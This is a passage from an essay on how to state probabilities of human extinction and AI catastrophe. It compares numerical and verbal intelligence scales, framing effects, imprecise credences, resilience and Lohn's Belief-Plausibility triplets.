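An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to comments in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than the public's could still be very large. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, as one commenter supposed, their medians for total extinction would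 fall to 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 170,000, and the experts would look less worried than the superforecasters.

Experts' answers can also depend on wording. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that in the 2023 survey, AI experts' median date for AI that could match humans at all tasks was 2047, but their median date for full automation of human labour was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but jobs consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should come 69 years after the first.

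By Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds and examples on superforecasters or experts, and no such test seems to have appeared since. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was then leading a large experiment on low probabilities. It had data from only a few hundred people, but some ways of asking were already producing more accurate forecasts than others. Researchers can check answers about rare causes of death against official records. Morris also describes plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. Even if a method works well there, we would still have to assume that it works for extinction.

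The percentage scale cannot explain Ord's estimate of one in six. He wrote his estimates as odds and listed one in a million for asteroids alongside one in ten for AI, so he was considering rare events and still gave a high figure. He may have made other mistakes, but his estimate is less likely than a survey answer of 2% to have been distorted by the scale.

### What stayed the same

The public's answers in percentages and in odds gave similar ratios between the risk of extinction from any cause and the risk of extinction from AI. The median for any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI in percentages, and twice as high in odds. The figure for AI had to be lower, because extinction from AI is one kind of extinction, but the two ratios did not have to be so close. This is only one comparison of medians, but it suggests that people may have fairly steady views about how risks compare without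 having a settled view of how large they are. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* likewise predicts less noise when people compare their own beliefs than when they state absolute numbers.

Many people in the public survey cannot have had a stable credence in extinction. They probably thought extinction was very unlikely but possible, and came up with a number only when asked for one.

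Researchers can test for this by asking for comparisons as well as numbers, as Morris suggests. Someone who puts extinction at 2% but also thinks it less likely than being killed by lightning has contradicted herself. An interviewer can show her both answers and ask which, if either, she wants to keep.

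## Are numbers better than words such as “unlikely”?

If people's percentages depend so heavily on how they are asked, it may seem more honest to say only that extinction is unlikely. Intelligence agencies have argued about whether to use words or numbers since the 1950s. Their analysts also have to judge unprecedented events on little evidence, and much of the research comparing the two comes from their field.

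### A “serious possibility”

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told their government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

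A similar misunderstanding came before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the American military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

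Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. He and a colleague first tried eleven phrases, but cut the list to five because they decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted even this. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets also argued that many readers take only a general impression from a report, however carefully its author has chosen the words. Kent admitted that this was true and said he deplored it.

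A survey published alongside Kent's essay shows that people agree much more closely on the meaning of some expressions than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark had 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers choose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. The analysts' most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, and 80% of their answers were within ten points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49% were within ten points of the most common answer, and most answers were spread between 25% and 95%. The policy officers tended to read the expressions as meaning lower probabilities than the analysts did, as the State Department official had in 1951.

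"Unlikely" is therefore less vague than it seems. Wark's range for it, 10% to 30%, is narrower than the range of about 6% to 50% that Ord allows around his estimate of one in six. However, the survey asked about words out of context or in sentences about ordinary foreign affairs. A reader told that human extinction is unlikely may well think of a probability far below 10%.

### The official scales

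American and British intelligence agencies now use scales much like Kent's. The table compares his chart with the scales in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees American intelligence, and in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Kent, 1964 | United States, 2015 | United Kingdom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |
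| (no term) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| (no term) | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

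The scales differ, and some have gaps. Read strictly, the British scale has no term for a 50% chance. Ord's estimate of one in six is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "highly unlikely" on the British scale, and it falls in a gap between two phrases on Kent's.

A scale also helps only if readers understand its words as the scale defines them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how people understand the words. Readers understood these scales better than those then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues tested the current American scale and found that it did not give readers the shared understanding one would expect for messages about national security. A later re-analysis,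 *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, accepts that the 2019 study's method of scoring agreement could seem too harsh, but still calls the study an important contribution.

For existential risk, the bottom of the scale is the biggest problem. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100, Fodor's 0.05% for AI and Ord's one in a million for asteroids all count as a "remote chance" on the British scale. That term covers everything from 5% down, so it can describe probabilities that differ by a factor of at least 50,000. The American scale stops at 1%, so it has no term for the last two figures.

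Governments need to distinguish between such small probabilities. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Britain's national security risk assessment generally includes events with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The top of the "remote chance" range is 5,000 times higher. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses percentages for accidents and natural hazards, for which departments have extensive data and models, but uses the intelligence scale for malicious attacks. This division is reasonable for floods and terrorism, but comparing the risks from asteroids and AI requires a single scale.

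### What analysts lose by using words

Canadian analysts provide some of the best evidence that people can put useful numbers on political judgements. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts chose from nine probabilities, including 0%, 10%, 25% and 40%. These numbers appeared in internal drafts but not in the finished reports.

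The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's early research on political experts. The analysts were underconfident, meaning that likely events happened more often than predicted and unlikely events less often. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme to correct for this, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

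Mandel and Barnes's correction turns a forecast of 10% into about 0.8%, which rounds to zero on the analysts' own scale. This hardly matters for an average over 1,514 ordinary forecasts, but it would cut Ord's one-in-ten estimate for an AI catastrophe to almost zero. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

The study also shows that a number is of little use unless the event is clearly defined. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not described the event precisely. Another 16% of the forecasts had no number because they relied on words such as "could" and "might", which were too vague to translate into one.

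Words can carry much of the same information if everybody knows which numbers they stand for. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 forecasts written in terms such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident, so the analysts' skill did not depend on writing percentages in their reports.

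Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people in the IARPA tournaments, on 380 questions about world politics, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range for the matching word. Under the American scale, for example, any forecast between 55% and 80% became 67.5%. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became.

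| Scale after rounding | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American seven-word scale | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three ranges, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two ranges, as when analysts write only "we judge that" | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

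Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague language consistently reduces accuracy, and that the loss is large when a scale has only two or three ranges. But the official seven-word scale lowers most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. If analysts use that scale and readers know it, very little accuracy is lost on questions of this kind.

The figures for superforecasters are enormous partly because they express the loss as a percentage of very low scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to an event that does not happen, which earns her a Brier score of 0.0001. If we divide the scale into seven equal ranges, her 1% becomes about 7%, and her score rises to 0.005. That is about 50 times worse, but both scores are excellent.

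When people other than superforecasters gave probabilities below about 14%, rounding them all to a single middle value usually slightly improved their logarithmic scores. Their small percentages were no more informative than a vague word would have been. The same rounding made superforecasters less accurate, so some people can distinguish between small probabilities, at least down to a few per cent.

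None of this shows how much precision matters below 1%, because differences that small barely change the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of extinction is one in a million and a forecaster reports 3%, the middle of the lowest American range. Her average score worsens by 0.0009. Reporting 67.5% when the true chance is 60% would worsen it by 0.0056, about six times as much. Yet with eight billion people alive, the first mistake raises the estimate of expected deaths from 8,000 to 240 million. A scale that loses almost no accuracy on political questions can therefore lose most of the information that matters about extinction.

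### Do numbers make people too sure?

Many officials avoid numbers because they fear that leaders will mistake a guess for a scientific result. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this worry "illusions of rigor" and tests it in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. If the worry is right, people who read numerical probabilities should be more willing to approve a risky action and less interested in gathering more information first.

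People who read numbers were instead less willing to support risky actions and more open to waiting for further information. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But the experiments compared numbers with words, so they did not test whether "16.7%" sounds more certain than "one in six", or whether a percentage sounds more scientific when the subject is extinction.

The results were less favourable to numbers when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Most people were already overconfident, and using numbers made them more so, especially those with the poorest judgement. The same could happen in the public debate about existential risk, where many people produce numbers as well as read them.

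Training and scrutiny may improve people's judgements. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training improved their performance. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. Ord and Bostrom also have sceptical readers, but those readers can't point to past catastrophes that Ord and Bostrom forecast badly.

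### The charge of false precision

The UK government says it uses words rather than numbers to avoid false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence allows. It explains that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and that readers might take a figure such as 55% too literally. Mark Lowenthal, the author of a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what the difference is between a six-in-ten and a seven-in-ten chance, "beyond greater conviction".

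The tournament results partly answer this question. Friedman, Baker and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal ranges into which a forecaster's probabilities could be rounded without measurably reducing accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, each about nine percentage points wide. So on questions about the next few months, the best forecasters can barely distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance. About three quarters of all forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five percent, which suggests that forecasters seldom tried to be much more precise.

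Nobody has shown that people can judge existential risk finely enough to justify a figure like Ord's "one in six". That figure sounds more exact than "one in five to one in ten", and far more exact than Ord's own range. Anyone who repeats it without his range misrepresents what he claimed.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which officials turn back into vague fears as soon as they hear them. Their example is Lina Khan, who thought a 15% chance of doom made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for an estimate about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%. They see no point in putting numbers on the fears, and prefer the blunt approach of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority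 without giving a probability.

The Khan example also supports using numbers. If she had said only that she was an optimist about AI, nobody would have discovered that she meant 15%. Her number let other people see how differently they used the word. Similarly, two people could both sign the Center for AI Safety's statement while one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many readers can't make good use of very small numbers, but those readers will not do better with "negligible", a word that Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves.

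A sensible compromise is to round to the nearest order of magnitude. Ord's one in six and the XPT experts' 6% for extinction both become one in ten. The superforecasters' 1% stays at one in a hundred, and Fodor's 0.05% for AI becomes one in a thousand. This gives six categories between one in ten and one in a million, which is fewer than the British scale has, but they suit rare events much better. The method fails for large probabilities, since it would round 50% up to 100%, but the ordinary word scales work well there.

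Rounding an estimate avoids false precision only if the evidence supports the order of magnitude. Aird doubted that anyone could be that confident about the risks in Ord's table. If he is right, even "about one in ten" is falsely precise.

### Likelihood and confidence

Another reply to the charge is to state separately how likely the event is and how good the evidence for that estimate is. The number alone does not show how good the evidence is. Alexander, for example, gave heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a process he knew almost nothing about.

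British analysts add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence to their probabilities. They base it on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Similarly, an astronomer might give a very low probability of a large asteroid impact with high confidence, and Ord could give one in ten for AI with low confidence. Readers would then know that Ord's figure is much closer to a guess.

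How likely a claim is and how good the evidence for it is are easy to confuse. In 2017, American intelligence agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the previous year's election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a list of words for probabilities, but its main conclusions used none of them. Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely the claim was or how good the evidence was.

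A National Intelligence University paper reports that senior officials were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. ODNI forbids analysts to combine them like this. The rule makes reports easier to follow, but also makes it easier to quote the probability without the confidence.

Percentages do not remove the confusion either. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation" and added that they could not say definitively that bin Laden was there, which would also have been true at 90%. The percentages did not show whether the advisers had different evidence or had drawn different conclusions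 from the same evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three parts: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI do badly on the first two. They are right, because the evidence is mostly indirect and informed people's estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a reason to attach "low confidence" to the number, but it does not show that a vague word would be better.

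### From months to centuries

The tournament forecasts had an average horizon of 76 days, and the Canadian ones had a horizon of about a year at most. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that precision helped at both the shorter and the longer horizons in their data, but they make no claim about forecasts over several years. Their method also needs known outcomes, so we can't use it to measure how much accuracy we would lose by replacing Ord's one in six with "very unlikely". We have no set of past centuries against which to score his forecast.

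Numbers communicate better than words however far ahead the forecast looks. A reader who sees "one in six" knows what Ord believes much better than one who sees "unlikely". But a number conveys a guess just as clearly as it conveys a measurement. The public's estimates of the chance of human extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, were both clear, even though they came from the same people.

Kent thought that analysts should sometimes give no odds. He wanted them to use the bare word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose chances they could not estimate. He hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans. But AI, engineered pandemics and asteroids are all possible causes of extinction, so the word does not help someone who has to decide which to prioritize.

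Officials seldom accepted "impossible to estimate" as an answer. When they insisted on figures, Kent's office sometimes supplied them as "assumptions for planning" rather than estimates. It once printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. The *Stern Review*'s yearly chance of extinction was an assumption of this kind, but Beard and colleagues counted it as an opinion about the risk.

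## Is the uncertainty too deep for a single number?

Kent's idea that analysts should sometimes give no odds has older roots in economics. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A roulette player faces a risk because she can work out the odds from the wheel. Cosmos Institute classes extinction from AI as uncertainty in Knight's sense.

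John Maynard Keynes had similar doubts. In 1921 he denied that people can give every probability a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities on some questions, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years' time. "We simply do not know," he wrote. The economist John Kay, quoted in Tax Research UK's *Just suppose we could say I don't know* (2012), called this attitude prescient; twenty years after Keynes's 1921 book on probability, Britain was fighting for its survival.

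Nobody in 1921 could have known what interest rates would be in 1941. But people can have some idea of what is likely without knowing what will happen. Someone in 1921 could sensibly have thought a rate of 5% more likely than 500%.

In a 2020 book, Kay and Mervyn King went further than Knight by describing "radical uncertainty". Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Dark Speculation*: Knight's uncertainty is about events we can list but can't give probabilities to, while radical uncertainty is about events we can't even list. Carpenter and colleagues think AI presents this deeper problem, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody knows the possible outcomes.

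That is true of an insurer who wants a separate price for each kind of AI disaster. It is less of a problem for a headline estimate, because humanity will either suffer an existential catastrophe by 2120 or not, which covers every possibility. Ord even included a one in thirty chance of catastrophe from dangers that nobody has foreseen. His figure is definite, but it is very hard to see what evidence could support it.

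Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They base the idea on a survey that asked American insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Those insurers had to estimate only the damage, while the AI underwriters would also have to estimate how likely each story is, which is harder.

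### Ellsberg's urn

Keynes said that people have to act even when they don't know the odds, and that they then behave as if they had calculated them. Savage's theorem turns this into an argument against Knight. If a person's choices are consistent enough, they fit a single set of credences, even if she says she doesn't know the odds. Suppose she would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads. Her choice shows that she gives rain more than 50%, and further choices would narrow the figure. On this view, no uncertainty is too deep for a number. Cosmos Institute objects that the resulting number looks like one of Knight's measurable risks, although nobody can test it against the world.

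In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which reasonable people seem to break Savage's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
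|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and prefer IV to III, because they like to know their chances. No single set of credences fits both preferences. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be a person's credences in red, blue and yellow. If she prefers I to II, then $r>b$, but if she prefers IV to III, then $b+y>r+y$, and so $b>r$.

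A follower of Savage can call this a mistake. Suppose a bettor may pick either of the unknown colours and flips a fair coin to choose between them. Her chance of winning is then $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12 y$, where $b$ and $y$ are now the true shares of blue and yellow. Those shares add up to 2/3, so her chance is 1/3, the same as for red. The unknown mixture therefore gives her no good reason to prefer red if she can choose her colour this way. People may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn to cheat them. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume.

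The coin works only because blue and yellow are symmetrical. No outcome is symmetrical with extinction in this way, so we may know even less about extinction than about the urn. But Ellsberg's example doesn't show that people have no credences at all, since everyone who understands the urn gives red a probability of 1/3 and should give blue no more than 2/3.

### A committee of credences

Some philosophers conclude that a belief can have a range of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) illustrates this idea before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable. Elga also cites another philosopher's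 example, a nuclear attack on an American city this century.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that such imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In his view, the imprecision comes from the evidence, not from limits on our speed or memory, so even a perfect reasoner with our evidence would have no single right number to find.

Formally, an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which gives a precise probability to every claim. We can picture the set as a committee whose members all have exact opinions that the evidence does not rule out. The person whose beliefs they represent thinks one event more likely than another if every member does, and has no settled view on which is more likely if the members disagree.

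The whole set of credences contains more information than the ranges do. Suppose a committee's credences run from 1% to 20% for extinction and from 2% to 40% for existential catastrophe. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them alone which event is more likely. But every member knows that extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so no member gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe.

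The approach also distinguishes beliefs that would get the same single number. Alexander gives 50% to both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias. Joyce would keep exactly 50% for the fair coin and give the other a range from 0 to 100%.

Precise credences can produce a range too. Ord's figures for separate hazards add up to about 19%, and the largest is 10% for AI. If we don't know how the hazards are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 19%. It is 10% if the other catastrophes could happen only in futures where AI also causes one, and 19% if no two could happen together. Ord's overall estimate of one in six falls within this range, but choosing any single figure requires a further assumption about how the hazards are related.

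A critic can object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If nobody can justify one in six, nobody can justify a range of exactly 6% to exactly 50% either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that every model of belief simplifies, and we should add only as much detail as we need. This is a fair answer for someone describing her own uncertainty, but it is less satisfying if a decision depends on where the range ends.

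### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga objects that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose someone who cares only about money knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

- Bet A: she loses \$10 if H is true and wins \$15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins \$15 if H is true and loses \$10 if it is false.

If she takes both bets, she gains \$5 whether or not H is true. If her credence in H is $p$, the expected value in dollars is $15-25p$ for A and $25p-10$ for B. With a single credence, she would refuse A only if $p$ were at least 60% and refuse B only if $p$ were at most 40%, so she would never refuse both.

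Now suppose her credence is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A runs from a loss of \$5 to a gain of \$12.50, and that of B from a loss of \$7.50 to a gain of \$10. Her committee disagrees about each bet, so it seems she may refuse A and then refuse B. She would end up with nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed her \$5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and that no good rule for acting on imprecise credences would prevent it.

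He considers several repairs. She could bet according to the middle of her range, 45%, but then she would value a ticket that pays \$100 if it rains at exactly \$45, as if her credence were precise. She could narrow her range to fit whatever she has just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain.

A commenter on Vasco Grilo's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2026), a forum post defending Elga, gives a more natural answer. Since the person offered the bets knows that B is coming, she can compare all four plans at the start and rule out refusing both. Elga had already rejected a similar idea, arguing that once she has refused A, the money at stake in B is the same as if she had never been offered A. He asks why her earlier refusal should oblige her to accept B if she cares only about money.

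Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a decision rule that avoids the problem by choosing the option whose worst expected value is highest. Suppose she follows this rule and knows she will follow it again when she is offered B. If she has taken A, adding B guarantees her \$5, while refusing B leaves her with a worst expected value of minus \$5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, B alone has a worst expected value of minus \$7.50, so she will refuse it and end up with nothing. She therefore takes A now and B later.

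Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this rule, but he points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more broadly that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets. They also point out that his argument would work against anybody who can't rank two very different goods. Someone who can't decide between careers in law and music may make a series of defensible choices and end up worse off than she needed to be, but few people would conclude that she must secretly have an exact ranking.

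Elga's argument therefore shows that a range is an incomplete guide to action, not that everyone needs a precise credence. A person who replaces Ord's one in six with a range of 6% to 50% still needs a rule for deciding when the two ends favour different choices.

### Ranges that never narrow

A very wide range of credences also makes it hard to learn from evidence. In the earlier example, three independent discoveries are each ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. A committee whose credences start between 1% and 50% ends up between 91% and 99.9%. If the committee instead includes every credence between 0 and 1, a member who started at one in a million ends up at about 0.1%, and one who started at one in a billion ends up at about one in a million. However strong the evidence is, some member started low enough to remain unconvinced, so the range still runs from 0 to 1.

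Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it affects far more than a few special cases. Some defenders of imprecise credences answer that nobody is ever completely ignorant, so the widest set is never the right one. Others would remove members of the set whose predictions have been very inaccurate.

Both replies are sensible, but somebody has to decide which credences to leave out. In the XPT, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. Narrowing a set that includes all these estimates would take a great deal of evidence. Excluding the lowest ones means judging which estimates are reasonable, and people already disagree about that.

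Ranges are also harder to grade than single numbers. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a proof that ranges have no strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that grades a range with a single number and always makes a forecaster's true range the one best answer. A weaker kind of scoring rule is possible, but nobody has settled how to judge whether one person's ranges are better than another's.

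### One number and its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2020) recommends keeping the single number and adding how resilient it is, meaning how little you would expect it to move if new evidence arrived. If your best guess is 0.37 but you are very unsure, he thinks you should say 0.37 and add that an hour's further thought might double or halve it, rather than replace it with "roughly 0.4".

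Suppose, for example, that someone has a coin of unknown bias and, before seeing any tosses, thinks every possible bias equally likely. If the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. If she has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only from 50% to 50.5%. Her credence starts at 50% in both cases, but it is much more resilient in the second case, and she doesn't need a range of probabilities to express that difference.

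Lewis would presumably object to rounding estimates to the nearest order of magnitude. Rounding Ord's one in six to one in ten cuts it by 40%, and the error carries over into any calculation that uses the rounded figure. One reader replied to Lewis that people in a pub would take an unrounded figure such as 12.4% as a sign of expertise. That is a good reason to state an estimate's resilience in the same sentence as the number, since people who repeat the number may otherwise leave the resilience out.

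Statements of resilience also have to fit the number they describe. A person's credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, because if she expected it to rise on balance, she should raise it already. Suppose her credence is one in six and she expects new evidence either to triple it or to divide it by three. The two can't be equally likely. She must give a one in four chance of moving up to 50% and a three in four chance of moving down to about 5.6%:

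$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac12+\tfrac34\times\tfrac1{18}=\tfrac16.$$

If she thinks both moves equally likely, her credence should be about 28%.

A forecast can be resilient simply because good evidence is unlikely to arrive. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI moved only a little during the XPT. By that test it was fairly resilient, but the arguments may have contained little that could settle the question. A forecaster who calls her credence resilient should therefore say what kind of information she expects it to withstand, such as another hour's thought, a year of experiments or a full understanding of how advanced AI systems work. Her credence might barely move after another hour's thought but change completely once she fully understood the systems. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* adds that she should leave out changes in her own ability, such as a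 1% chance of a brain injury that ruins her judgement.

Resilience also does not justify the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, because a person who maximises expected value treats a fragile 1/3 and a resilient 1/3 alike when she can bet only once. Joyce's supporters count this against single credences, while Savage's supporters think it is correct. The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to tell readers how good her evidence is.

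### Belief and Plausibility

A more recent proposal, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds two quantities to the probability. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk. For example, researchers have found that AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but nobody knows how real crises will develop or how often leaders will follow an AI system's advice.

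Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in a star, in his technical sense, is the share of sides you know have one, which is 1/6. The Plausibility of a star is the share that could have one, which is 4/6, since you have ruled out only the two blank sides. The gap of 3/6 between the two is your ignorance.

He writes this as a triplet $[C,N,I]$, where $C$ is certainty that the event will happen, $N$ is certainty that it won't, and $I$ is ignorance. The three parts add up to 1. Belief is $C$, and Plausibility is $C+I$, or $1-N$. The die's triplet is $[1/6,2/6,3/6]$.

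These ideas come from a theory of evidence that the mathematician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, and they make most sense when applied to unreliable witnesses. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. Her testimony gives you a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt and a Belief of 0 in his innocence. The remaining 0.2 is ignorance, because if she is unreliable, you learn nothing from her testimony and he could still be guilty.

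Lohn calculates an ordinary probability from a triplet as

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}.$$

For the die, this is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. He then considers a 25% estimate from a group of people worried about extinction from AI, and shows that it could reflect very different states of evidence. The table lists the die, his two triplets for the 25% estimate, and a third triplet he mentions. The last column gives the result of splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead.

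| Triplet $[C,N,I]$ | Belief | Plausibility | $C/(C+N)$ | $C+I/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

Someone with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that it favours survival by three to one. Someone with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence, and the little she has also favours survival by three to one. Both would answer 25% if asked for a probability. Lohn is right that a policymaker would want to know which of them gave that answer.

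Under the same method, a sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, and a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives it 25%. Both have the same Belief in catastrophe, so the 250-fold gap comes entirely from how much evidence each thinks there is against it.

### How well does the proposal work?

Lohn's formula ignores the size of $I$, which has strange results. In a footnote, he compares ignorance to a uniform prior of 0.5. If that means giving each unseen side of the die an even chance of a star, the probability of rolling a star is 1/6 + 1/4, or 5/12. To get 1/3, we assume instead that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Laplace's rule, applied to the three sides we have seen, gives each unseen side a 2/5 chance of a star, which makes the probability of rolling one 11/30. All three answers are possible, and each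 depends on an assumption about the unseen sides.

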